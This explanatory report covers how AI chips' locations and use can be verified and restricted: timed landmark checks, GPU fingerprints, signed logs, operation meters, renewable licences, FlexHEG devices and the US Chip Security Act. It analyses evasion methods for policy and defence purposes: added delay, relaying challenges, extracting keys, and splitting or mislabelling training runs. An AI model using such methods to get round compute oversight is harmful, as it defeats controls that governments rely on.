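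The industry has given mixed signals about whether chip tracking is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in the proposed Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in November Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). By the end of that month, Nvidia was requiring some foreign cloud companies to use its own software to prove where their GPUs are, according to Stanciuc (*Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*, 2026).

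People disagree about whether location checks are ready partly because they mean different things by "ready". A firmware update that makes chips sign and return a number looks close, but a check that a hostile government can't defeat is much further away. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider treaties between states. They think location checks on chips would probably need better protection against tampering first. Most of the verification methods they survey need years of research.

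### Why not satellites?

GPS is poorly suited to locating AI chips, even though it can locate a receiver to within 3 to 100 metres, compared with 10 to 1,000 kilometres for delay-based methods. The signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre, and they are easy to fake because civilian GPS signals carry nothing that proves where they came from. Researchers at the University of Texas once steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments detecting the change, and another team faked GPS signals with equipment that cost about $200. A GPS receiver also calculates and reports its own position, so the verifier has to trust both the receiver and whoever controls it.

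Some newer satellite services, including one from Europe's Galileo system, broadcast signals with a built-in proof of origin. O'Gara and colleagues think these could complement timed checks, especially near borders, where an error of 100 kilometres matters. The signals would be harder to forge, but someone could still record a genuine one and replay it later, so the chip would need a secure clock nearby. Its owner would also have to install an antenna.

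Phone masts and wifi networks can locate a device to within about 50 to 500 metres in a city. But the owner can imitate these signals too, and the chip would usually need its own antenna. IAPS thinks satellite and phone-mast methods are good enough for checking companies that are very afraid of being caught, but not anyone with a strong reason to cheat.

### Slower, faster and forwarded replies

The owner of a diverted chip controls the building, the power supply and the local network. The owner can most easily interfere with the check by slowing the replies down, which makes the circles bigger. Delay works well against methods that estimate a most likely position. IAPS cites a 2010 study in which added delay moved the apparent position by up to 1,000 kilometres with a 74% chance of escaping notice. Delay works much less well if the verifier sets a time limit and treats a chip as unverified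 until it replies within that limit. If half of all honest chips also miss the limit, though, a diverted chip won't stand out among them, which is another reason to put landmarks close to the approved sites.

The owner can also try to speed up replies. A private fibre line avoids the detours and congestion of the public internet, so a distant chip that uses one can seem closer than it is. Such a line could beat a time limit based on ordinary internet speeds. If the limit assumes light travelling through fibre in a straight line, a private line can at best match it, but a radio or laser link could still beat it because signals travel faster through air than through glass. No link can beat a limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum, but that limit fails to clear many chips whose owners are honest.

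A third method is to leave a small computer at the approved site that forwards each challenge to the real chip abroad and returns the chip's reply. The signature is genuine, so cryptography alone can't detect the trick. Thieves have used it against wireless car keys and contactless payment cards. Stefan Brands and David Chaum published the classic defence, distance bounding, in the 1990s (*Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols*, 2026). The verifier sends a series of challenges and accepts only replies that arrive too quickly to have taken a detour. For chips, this defence is strong when the detour is long. Guangzhou is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so forwarding a challenge there and back through fibre adds at least 25 milliseconds, and a landmark in Kuala Lumpur with a limit of 10 milliseconds would reject the reply.

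A loose time limit can let a chip pass the check from the wrong place. Replies from correctly located chips vary in speed, so the verifier has to set the limit above the slowest reply it is willing to accept. Each millisecond between that limit and the fastest such reply can let a chip be about 100 kilometres of fibre farther away without being detected, according to *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes a system with less slack. It would put a 5G radio and the security hardware in the same package as the GPU and install a private 5G cell, run by a licensed phone company, at every approved site. The timed message would then bypass the owner's computers.

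They tested the timing in a simulation. On ordinary 5G, round trips without forwarding varied by 39 milliseconds, and the system reliably caught forwarding only at distances of 2,000 kilometres or more. On a version of 5G designed for fast and steady responses, the variation fell to 2.6 milliseconds. The system then rejected 27% of replies forwarded 150 kilometres, 99% at 250 kilometres and all at 300. The simulated cell served one device and carried no other traffic, whereas thousands of chips might share a cell in a real data centre. The design also requires a new chip package, so it couldn't help with chips already on the market.

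Rajaraman and colleagues also show that a strict check can easily flag honest chips. They set the limit so that one honest reply in 1,000 would miss it. If misses are independent, the chance that an honest chip misses at least once in 1,000 checks is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. In the simulation, this happened to 11 of 20 honest chips. Checking 100,000 chips once a day would produce about 100 false alarms a day, far too many for BIS to investigate.

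Counting misses over time works much better. When Rajaraman and colleagues flagged only chips that had missed at least nine of their last 1,000 checks, they flagged none of the 20 honest chips. They caught all 20 chips whose replies they forwarded over 100 kilometres, after a median of 374 checks. Twenty chips are too few to establish a false alarm rate, particularly since the researchers set the time limit using the same data. But the principle is sound and would also suit internet-based checks.

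### Copied keys

Every chip signs its replies with its own key, so a lawful chip at the approved site can't produce the signature of a missing one. But if the owner can extract the missing chip's key and load it into another device at the approved site, that device will give correct and fast replies for as long as it stays plugged in. Timing the replies won't expose the substitution, because they do come from the approved site. Scher and Thiergart call the protection of this key the main security issue for location checks.

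A chip's key is hard to extract. According to AI Frontiers, Nvidia's documents place the key on the chip itself, where it is tiny and reachable only with highly specialised tools. But Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that Nvidia didn't design its security features to resist advanced attacks by people with physical access to the chip, and that suitable laboratory equipment exists. A smuggler with 1,000 chips would have to extract 1,000 keys, which is a deterrent if each chip needs its own laboratory session. A software flaw that revealed the keys of a whole product line would weaken the location check far more.

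One defence is to make chips more tamper-resistant, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes. Another is to identify each chip by manufacturing differences that its owner can't copy. No two chips are exactly alike, and software can measure some of these differences.

In May 2026, Tee and Happel tested such a fingerprint on 24 rented Nvidia H200s. Their program makes the processors inside a GPU race to update a shared counter and records the order in which they reach it. The order depends on small physical differences between chips. It also depends on a random number the verifier supplies, so an owner can't reuse an old result. They ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two random numbers, for a total of 480 runs. They used eight runs from each set of ten as the registered fingerprint and tried to identify the chip from the other two. A single run identified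 the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of the two runs was right every time.

This is a good result for a first attempt, and using 24 chips of the same model made the test harder than the one in Alpay and Alpay. Their fingerprint is of a different kind, based on how long each part of a GPU takes to reach each part of its memory. It barely changed during six hours of heavy use, and it distinguished an RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000 perfectly. But those are different products, and someone who wanted to swap chips would choose a replacement of the same model. A real registry would also hold hundreds of thousands of chips, far more than either test included. Tee and Happel still have to find out whether their fingerprint survives shipping, changes in temperature and years of use.

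Speed is a bigger problem. The fingerprint has to be part of the timed reply, since otherwise a chip in China could compute it at leisure and send it to the approved site. But each run takes about 2.9 seconds, and each millisecond saved can hide 100 kilometres of distance. An owner who made the program run just 1% faster, perhaps by overclocking the chip, would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to forward messages through 2,900 kilometres of fibre. That is further than from Kuala Lumpur to Guangzhou. As Tee and Happel acknowledge, the method is secure only if nobody can speed up the program or simulate the chip. For now, then, fingerprints can't replace keys. Tee and Happel suggest developing many different fingerprinting programs, so that an owner who had defeated the known ones might still be caught by a new one.

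### Dishonest landmarks

The verifier also has to trust its own landmarks. Someone who takes control of a landmark can make it report any response time they choose. IAPS cites research in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks shifted a device's apparent position by about 700 kilometres. A simple time limit can be even more fragile, because one fast reply is enough to clear a chip. If the only landmark within range is compromised, whoever controls it can clear every diverted chip in the region.

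Requiring fast replies to two landmarks with different operators would make this much harder. Landmarks can also check each other, since their locations are known, as is roughly how long a message between them should take. A single faulty landmark among 169 was easy to spot in June, and O'Gara and colleagues cite a method that still works when some landmarks give false results. A region with only a few landmarks is harder to protect. A landmark inside China would give more precise measurements of chips there, but the Chinese military could easily get at it. Attackers could also flood the landmarks with traffic, so that legitimate chips would miss their checks along with the diverted ones.

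### A smuggler and a state

The shell company in Malaysia from the earlier example probably won't try any of this. It plans to sell its chips and disappear, so it can leave them unplugged or let the buyer ignore the challenges. The check might then reveal within weeks that the chips are missing, but by then there may be nobody left to fine.

A larger company that wants to stay in business has more reason to try to fool the check and more to lose if the attempt fails. IAPS expects timed checks to deter most such companies, especially when combined with a registry. Faking a chip's position is easiest when the chip is within a few hundred kilometres of where it is supposed to be. A company that wanted to run chips secretly in Shanghai would therefore do best to register them nearby, and couldn't easily use chips registered in Canada. It would also have to keep up the deception without a mistake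 for as long as it used the chips.

A state has better options. It can pay a laboratory to extract keys, order its telecoms companies to help and use its intelligence services against the landmarks. It may also not care much about being caught. IAPS argues that checks are still worthwhile because they make a secret cluster more expensive to run and sometimes catch a mistake. It compares them to a spam filter that stops most junk mail but misses the cleverest. The comparison is fair for export controls, since each chip that doesn't reach China is a small success. It is less reassuring for a treaty, because the clusters that escaped detection would be the ones a government had worked hardest to hide.

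Scher and Thiergart, who have that kind of opponent in mind, note that inspectors could start counting chips in data centres immediately if governments let them in. Checks run on the chips themselves would be less intrusive but would need better security first.

### Chips that never get a challenge

A timed check misses chips that nobody has installed yet, as the relabelling in the Malaysian warehouse showed. American officials have tried to cover part of this gap with tracking devices. They secretly put them in some chip shipments that they thought likely to end up in China, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker in the packaging can show where a box went, but it won't follow the chips once somebody unpacks them.

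Some lawful data centres are cut off from outside networks to protect them from hackers, so a landmark can't reach chips there either. O'Gara and colleagues list this as an open problem. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, suggests that auditors visit such sites regularly. That is sensible, but it gives anyone who would rather avoid the timed check a reason to declare a site offline.

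Chips sold before the system starts are another gap. People running chips already smuggled into China have no reason to install a firmware update that would expose them. Fingerprints don't help here, because the manufacturer has to record a chip's fingerprint before selling it. China also makes its own AI chips, which an American registry would not list. A treaty could require every manufacturer to register its chips, and inspectors would then have to watch the factories to make sure no chip left unregistered.

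Finally, a chip can pass every location check while serving a forbidden customer over a network. Detecting this requires monitoring what the chip is doing or who its customers are.

### When a chip goes silent

A diverted chip will often stop replying, but chips also stop replying when they break, lose power, go into storage or end up behind a new firewall. The more common these innocent causes are, the less suspicious a missing reply is.

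Suppose a verifier monitors 100,000 chips, of which smugglers have diverted 1,000. All of the diverted chips are silent, and so are 2% of the other 99,000 on any given day. About a third of the 2,980 silent chips are therefore diverted, compared with one in 100 of all chips. This makes silence very useful for choosing which chips to investigate, but poor evidence in court, because about two-thirds of silent chips have an innocent explanation.

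A long silence is stronger evidence of diversion than a short one. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 data-centre GPUs in which about 0.45% a year needed replacing. At that rate, around 450 of the 99,000 chips that weren't diverted would fail permanently in a year. If the others all eventually replied, about 1,450 chips would still be silent at the end of the year, and more than two thirds of them would be diverted. In practice the share would be lower, because owners also retire chips or switch them off for months. It would also be suspicious if 500 chips from one buyer stopped replying in the same week, because they wouldn't all have broken independently. A power cut could explain it, but that is easy to confirm.

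A reasonable rule would give the owner of a chip that stops responding a few weeks to reconnect it or produce it for inspection, broken or not. If BIS ignored chips that stopped responding, a smuggler could defeat the system by pulling out a cable, but treating every lost connection as a violation would punish owners for power cuts. Inspectors would have to test whatever the owner showed them, because smugglers have fooled inspectors with dummy servers.

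## What else can a chip reveal or restrict?

A location check can't show whether a chip in an approved building is being used by a forbidden customer or to train a forbidden model. Other features of the chip might help.

A chip can produce evidence about its own work, such as which software it loaded, how many operations it performed and which other chips it exchanged data with. To find out who owns the company that rented the chip, a monitor needs the cloud company's records of customers, chip-hours and payments. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the technical feasibility of 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware and considers billing records usable today. But a customer can spread work over several cloud companies or rent through a shell company, and a dishonest operator can falsify its records. A monitor can check those records against the chips' logs, which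 might show, for example, that chips billed to a university for weather simulations were training a language model.

### Signed logs

Secure boot makes a chip check, each time it starts, that its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature. Confidential computing, which builds on this, runs a customer's code in a sealed-off environment that even the machine's owner can't read. The chip signs a statement of which code is inside, using a key that the manufacturer fused into the chip. Cloud customers already use confidential computing to protect their data, and Nvidia's H100 supports both features.

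Two companies, EQTY Lab and Mithril Security, are trying to use these features to create a credible record of how a developer trained a model, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025). In EQTY's approach, the processors' keys sign a record of the first software the machine loads and a temporary key, which then signs any code or data loaded later. An auditor with the full logs can then confirm that this software ran on this hardware.

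In another version, the chip saves snapshots of its memory at random moments and securely stores a hash of each one. A hash is a short code that would change if anyone altered the snapshot. The developer later has to produce snapshots that match the hashes, along with the code and data that lead from each snapshot to the next. Because the developer can't choose when the snapshots are taken, a false history that fits them is hard to invent.

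The main weakness is that a developer can log one job honestly and run another on the same chips without logging it. The monitor therefore also has to account for enough of the chips' time that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting.

Existing chips only partly support logs. In April 2025, Nvidia's confidential computing did not yet work across several servers. A year later, Ansari still considered scale the technology's main limitation, since the largest training runs use thousands of chips. One common physical attack disturbs a chip's voltage as the chip checks a signature, which can make it accept forged firmware. Petrie and Aarne think logs may be secure enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat them, but probably not against a skilled opponent with unlimited physical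 access.

### Counting operations

Metering measures how much work a chip does. The H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory transfers and power, and a chip could sign its readings just as it signs its replies to a landmark server. Ansari considers these counters the cheapest kind of meter but also the easiest to cheat, because Nvidia designed them for debugging and firmware can access them.

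Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, which is roughly the H100's top speed in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they achieve 40% of that speed. Thirty days is 2,592,000 seconds, and the total is

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^25 operations.

This is just over the threshold in *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2025. The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities", and its developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their global turnover or €15 million.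 The threshold dates from 2023, and in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to pass it within months. The Memphis cluster, with its 100,000 H100s, could perform that many operations in about three days.

The EU relies on developers' own figures, which it could compare with readings from a signed meter. But if the developer split the same run equally among five data centres, each site's meters would correctly show about 2 × 10^24 operations, a fifth of the threshold. The readings would not show that the five sites were training a single model, which had crossed the threshold. The developer could also split the run in time, by stopping after two weeks, saving the half-trained model and declaring the second half a new project.

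A developer could also hide a training run by mislabelling it. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer who claims that 80% of a data centre's work is inference (running finished models) when the whole site is being used for training. In the 10,000-chip example, the declared training would come to only 2 × 10^24 operations. If a developer's logs account for 90% of the cluster's time over a year, the missing 10% is equivalent to more than 36 days of the entire cluster, which is enough for the whole run.

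### Licences that run out

Renewable licences, an approach often called offline licensing, make a chip stop or slow down unless an authority keeps approving its use. The chip generates a random number, which its owner sends to the authority. If the authority approves, it signs the number and returns it as a licence. The chip checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its allowance, which falls with each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops. Petrie (2025) chose this design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, disconnected and in an unknown place.

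At the speeds in the training example, a licence for 10^21 operations would last one chip about a month. Petrie's design also resets the allowance to zero whenever the chip is switched on. A smuggler has to unplug a chip to move it, so it would be locked when switched back on.

A smuggler could still get a licence by sending the chip's random number to an accomplice at the approved site, who would request one as usual. Licensing lets the authority act on evidence but produces little itself, so the authority needs some other reason to refuse, such as a failed location check or a missing log.

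Some of the technology is already on sale. O'Gara and colleagues note that Intel On Demand requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain processor features. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) estimated that existing AI chips could support licensing through a firmware update within a year, provided they could verify firmware, block rollback to older versions, and store data securely when powered off. An attacker with expensive equipment might still defeat the firmware on one chip, though doing so reliably on thousands of chips would be harder.

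Petrie's more secure version needs new chips. It would spread up to 10,000 small circuits across each chip. Each circuit would check licences independently and control an essential piece of logic. At 40,000 transistors each, the circuits would take up about 0.5% of an H100. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the logic beside them. An attacker who stole the authority's signing key could instead issue unlimited licences. Petrie suggests splitting control of the key among several parties and using different keys for different batches of chips.

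### Limits on connections

Training a large model requires chips to work together. In a common method, each chip processes part of the data, calculates corrections to the model, called gradients, and shares them with the others. Inference needs far less communication between groups of chips, because the questions and answers are mostly short pieces of text. Limiting the connections between groups of chips therefore restricts training more than inference.

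Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast links to each other and very slow links to everything else. One proposal that Ansari describes would keep traffic outside such a group below one gigabyte per second, while the H100's fast links carry 900 gigabytes per second. A model with 100 billion parameters produces about 200 gigabytes of gradients per step, at two bytes per gradient. Sending them once takes about a fifth of a second over the fast links and more than three minutes under the proposed limit. Training takes many thousands of steps, so an ordinary run across several groups would be too slow to be practical.

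A manufacturer could give each chip a cryptographic identity and a cap on how many other chips it may connect to, instead of fixing the groups at the factory. A regulator could raise or lower the cap. This design would make it easier to replace broken chips, but an attacker could try to raise the cap.

No current AI chip enforces such limits. Ansari calls chip-level limits speculative, while Scher and Thiergart think limits need only minor changes to existing technology. But Scher and Thiergart assume that inspectors can enter the data centre and monitor the equipment, so they disagree with Ansari less than it seems.

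The greater worry is that training methods are changing. If groups exchange updates once every 500 steps instead of after each one, the three-minute delay averages 0.4 seconds a step. Ansari reports that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a cheat need not tamper with every chip, because a few compromised devices could carry combined gradients between groups. A limit on connections also would not stop an operator from renting chips to a forbidden customer for inference.

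### The guarantee processor

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would combine many of these functions in one device. A small "guarantee processor" would sit between the AI chip and the outside world and inspect what goes in and out. A sealed enclosure would protect both. The design would be open so that rival governments could check it for hidden weaknesses, and they could update the device's rules as AI changed.

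Petrie and Aarne explain how guarantee processors could count operations across a whole cluster. Each processor keeps a list of every chip whose work could have influenced the data it holds, with the number of operations each chip has performed. It attaches the list to any data it sends. The receiving processor merges this list with its own and keeps the larger figure for each chip.

If chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back, the list shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, or 3,000 in total. A single running total would count A's work twice and reach 5,000. For a cluster with a million sources, the list would take only about 30 megabytes. In the five-site example, the lists would merge as soon as the sites exchanged updates, and the merged list would show the full 10^25.

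A developer might still carry a half-trained model out on a disk and bring it back as "new data". The guarantee processor would therefore accept large amounts of outside data only if an auditor had inspected it or it had been held for a set time. With a cap of 10^26 operations per run and a three-month hold, a developer would need ten runs to reach 10^27, with nine holds between them, or more than two years of waiting.

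The enclosure is harder to build than the counter. Sensors such as a fine mesh of wires would detect a break-in, and the device would then erase its keys or permanently disable the chip. In April 2025 only four devices on the market held the highest US security rating for this kind of protection, and they were built to guard cryptographic keys. An AI chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, which its enclosure must release while still keeping probes out. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably break even the best enclosures available now, at an unknown cost per device. If inspectors can visit, it may be enough for the enclosure to show that someone has opened it.

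Even a perfect device could not settle some questions, such as what a user intends to do with a model's output. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* gives the example of a model searching for flaws in a computer system. The computation may be the same whether the user plans to fix the flaws or exploit them.

### Reporting and restricting

Logs and meters show what a chip has done, while licences and connection limits restrict what it can do. Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* similarly distinguishes oversight from rule enforcement. FlexHEG could do either, depending on its firmware.

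The main objection to reporting is that it exposes secrets. A memory snapshot can contain the model itself, which may be the most valuable thing a company owns. Companies could keep the logs sealed unless something went wrong, like an aircraft's black box, or release them after a delay. FlexHEG would go further by checking the data locally and issuing only a certificate that, for example, a training run stayed below a certain number of operations. If the check wrongly flags a developer, however, the developer may still have to reveal its real work to show that it complied. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the developer could instead reproduce the error with a harmless job.

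Mistakes matter much more when a mechanism can restrict what a chip does, not just report it. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, though nobody has systematically tested it against people who disguise their work. Suppose a similar program checks 1,000 jobs in a data centre for forbidden training runs, 10 of the jobs are forbidden, and it correctly classifies 95% of each kind. It would flag nine or ten of the forbidden jobs and about 50 lawful ones. The regulator would have about 60 jobs to investigate if the program only reports, but about 50 honest customers would lose their work if it shuts jobs down automatically.

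Licences can also fail when no one suspects wrongdoing. Petrie suggests making them last for days to give engineers time to repair a broken network link. But a power cut would reset every allowance to zero, and an honest data centre would need thousands of new licences before it could restart, perhaps while its network was still down. Petrie's emergency plan includes satellite links and delivering licences on storage devices. If someone destroyed every copy of the signing keys, the chips would never work again.

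Whoever issues the licences can also stop a country's data centres by letting them lapse. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats this as an advantage, a "pause button" for dangerous AI development. Ansari expects that many states would not accept one party holding this power. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends caution with verification tools that can also enforce rules, and suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

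Licences complicate that safeguard because the chips stop unless someone renews them. If five governments must all sign each renewal, any one of them can shut the chips down by refusing. If any three of the five signatures are enough, it takes three refusals to stop the chips, but a thief needs only three keys instead of five to forge a licence. If each government independently fails to sign on time on one day in 100, the five-signature rule would accidentally interrupt renewals on about 5% of days, and the three-signature rule on about one day in 100,000.

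A mechanism that only reports avoids most of these dangers and is the better place to start when an authority can punish violations by other means. Restrictions are more useful against people who don't fear punishment, such as a smuggler whose shell company has already dissolved, but they are also the mechanisms a hostile state has most reason to break. Burga wants to reward manufacturers for adding both kinds of mechanism but would still not export the modified chips to China or Russia.

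### Replacing the chips

Firmware updates are fast but inherit the weaknesses of existing chips. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in less than two years and then fit it to existing machines. Petrie and Aarne suggest fitting it by replacing the network card, which already handles traffic between servers.

Building the protection into the chips themselves would take much longer. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to add it to all the leading designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stop being useful for the most advanced AI. If manufacturers began in December 2026, the change would be complete between mid-2030 and late 2034. Ansari cites similar figures of 18 months to four years for development, followed by four years for deployment.

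Older chips, including those already smuggled into China, would keep working after that, even if they were too slow for the largest training runs.

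## Should location checks be required by law?

The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location checks, or a substitute such as site audits, for advanced AI chips sent abroad. In early December 2026, Congress was close to passing it. Exported chips stay in use for years, so a law that applies only to new exports takes a long time to cover most of the chips abroad.

### What the bill requires

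Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025 with seven cosponsors, including Foster, a Democrat. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the indictment of a Super Micro co-founder a week before the vote had given the bill new urgency.

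Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the main provisions of the committee's text. Within a year of enactment, Commerce must require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip exported to, or transferred within, a foreign country. The mechanism must reliably show whether the chip has been illegally diverted to a "destination of concern", using techniques already feasible on enactment. The requirement also covers exports to allies, which makes sense because smugglers buy through third countries.

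In June, Huizenga proposed a slightly different version for the annual defence bill. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) defines the destinations of concern as countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, plus any others that Commerce adds. It covers chips designed or marketed for data centres, and computers that contain them, but not gaming GPUs, ordinary central processors or network switches. It accepts any of these as a security mechanism:

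- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements by a company with a US headquarters, or by another that Commerce considers reliable, that it can account for all its chips and has kept them under secure control
- timed replies to a landmark server, using software or firmware
- any other method that Commerce decides can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

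A data centre could therefore comply without any remote check of location, although ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* predicts that location verification would be the main method. Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that the "periodic" audit visits need not be random or unannounced. A company that knows when the auditors are coming can borrow servers for the day.

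The committee's text also requires a rule that someone must notify BIS if, after a reasonable time for repairs, a mechanism still fails to confirm that a chip is outside the forbidden destinations. The rule would also cover evidence of tampering or spoofing. A chip that remains unresponsive would have to be reported even if nobody suspected its owner of smuggling.

### How the bill changed

The original bill was stricter. It required location verification before export, according to AGORA's *H.R. 3447 Chip Security Act* (2025), and set shorter deadlines.

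| | Original bill, May 2025 | Committee text, March 2026 | Defence-bill proposal, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic checks required | Within 180 days | Within one year | Within one year |
| Accepted methods | Location verification | Location verification, site audits and others | Location verification, site audits and others |
| Rule on reporting failed checks | Required within 180 days | Required within one year | Optional |
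| Study of stronger checks | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| Stronger checks, if Commerce finds them appropriate | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |

If the June version became law at the end of December 2026, Commerce would have until late July 2027 to report which mechanisms it planned to use, until late September to propose regulations, and until the end of the year to require basic checks. Stronger checks might not arrive until the end of 2030.

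Rehman assumes that pressure from the Semiconductor Industry Association lengthened the deadlines. The association's public objection in March 2026 can't have caused the main delay, because the U.S. House's draft amendment of August 2025, written for the previous defence bill, already allowed a year. Earlier lobbying might have caused that delay.

The weaker reporting rule worries me less because BIS has another way to find out, but it is still a serious loss.

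Under the June version, an owner who learned that 500 chips were missing might have no duty to tell anyone. Commerce could still verify where chips are and record each one's location and current user, in effect keeping a registry, but the registry is optional too. Rehman would make it compulsory, partly because the records could be used under a future treaty.

In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office estimates that the committee's version of the bill would require ten more staff at BIS and $12 million through 2031. The staff would write regulations, process licences, find unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The estimate doesn't mention staff to investigate chips that fail the location check, which could number in the thousands.

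### Where the bill stands

Attaching a provision to the defence bill is a good way to get it passed because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but companies that dislike the provision can try to have it removed during negotiations. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that Nvidia and its rival AMD lobbied the Trump administration in September to strip or soften the chip-export provisions. In November, lawmakers and advocates told Reuters that passage had become more likely after news that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent (*Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*, 2026). Huang disputes that the person was an agent.

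Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other bills to the defense bill. As of 4 December the negotiators had not released the final text, so the reporting duty could still change, and the bill was not yet law.

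### Nvidia's own software

Nvidia announced a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. Customers install it to watch their GPUs' power use, workload and temperature across data centres. It also estimates location from the delay in messages to Nvidia's servers. Nvidia planned to offer the location feature first on its Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, because they support attestation better than older chips. The company confirmed that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not discuss whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

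An optional check is much less useful for catching smugglers, because they won't opt in and their chips will be hidden among those of honest customers who never installed the software. In the earlier example, smugglers have diverted 1,000 of 100,000 chips. If every owner has to take part and 2% of honest chips are silent, about one in three silent chips is diverted. If the check is voluntary and 60% of honest owners install it, about 41,800 chips are silent, and only one in 42 of those is diverted.

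On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Faisal reports that the software can track processors for US government audits. A neocloud that wants Nvidia's next chips has a strong reason to comply, but a shell company that plans to disappear doesn't care about future supplies. Nvidia can also drop the requirement at any time, and other chipmakers don't have to copy it. The best argument for a law is that it could cover every manufacturer and give BIS the results.

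### Is it feasible, and is it safe?

The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible," which conflicts with Foster's account of what Nvidia told him. Foster has an interest in the bill, and he acknowledged that Nvidia never put anything in writing. Nvidia didn't respond when asked about it. Foster's account alone would be weak evidence, but Nvidia has since made customers use software that estimates location, which makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible.

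The association's objection applies better to the original bill, which set a 180-day deadline and insisted on location verification. The newer versions require only techniques that are already feasible, and they accept audits. It is still doubtful whether a firmware check could withstand a hostile state, but the bill doesn't require that level of security.

Another objection is that checks would make chips less secure. *Chip Wall* (Shao, 2026), a law journal note, criticises the bill on cybersecurity grounds. A timed check needs a network path to the chip and extra code to answer the challenge, and either might give hackers a way in. The registry would also tempt thieves and foreign spies, because it would show who held the most valuable chips and where.

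The security risk depends on the design. An attacker could do little with a chip that can only sign a random number and send it back, but much more with one that accepts remote shutdown commands. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued that kill switches and backdoors would be a gift to hackers. His argument is a good one against kill switches but much weaker against signed replies.

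Huizenga's June text only partly addresses the problem. It does not direct Commerce to require any mechanism that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. But its instruction to prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks applies only to the later, stronger checks. Congress could easily extend that instruction to the basic checks.

### Sales, trust and easier exports

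In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) urges lawmakers to leave the chip measures out of the defence bill to avoid harming the American AI chip industry. Foreign customers might prefer a rival's chips if American ones report their location to Washington. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, so it would lose any sales mainly in other countries. Nobody has good figures for how many customers would leave.

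Location checks are meant to prevent some sales, such as those to smugglers who buy chips through shell companies, whether or not the manufacturer knows about the smuggling. The concern about losing honest customers is more reasonable. The June text would let Commerce waive the requirements only if they put an undue burden on American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and if other export powers had failed to deal with competing foreign chips. Commerce would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis.

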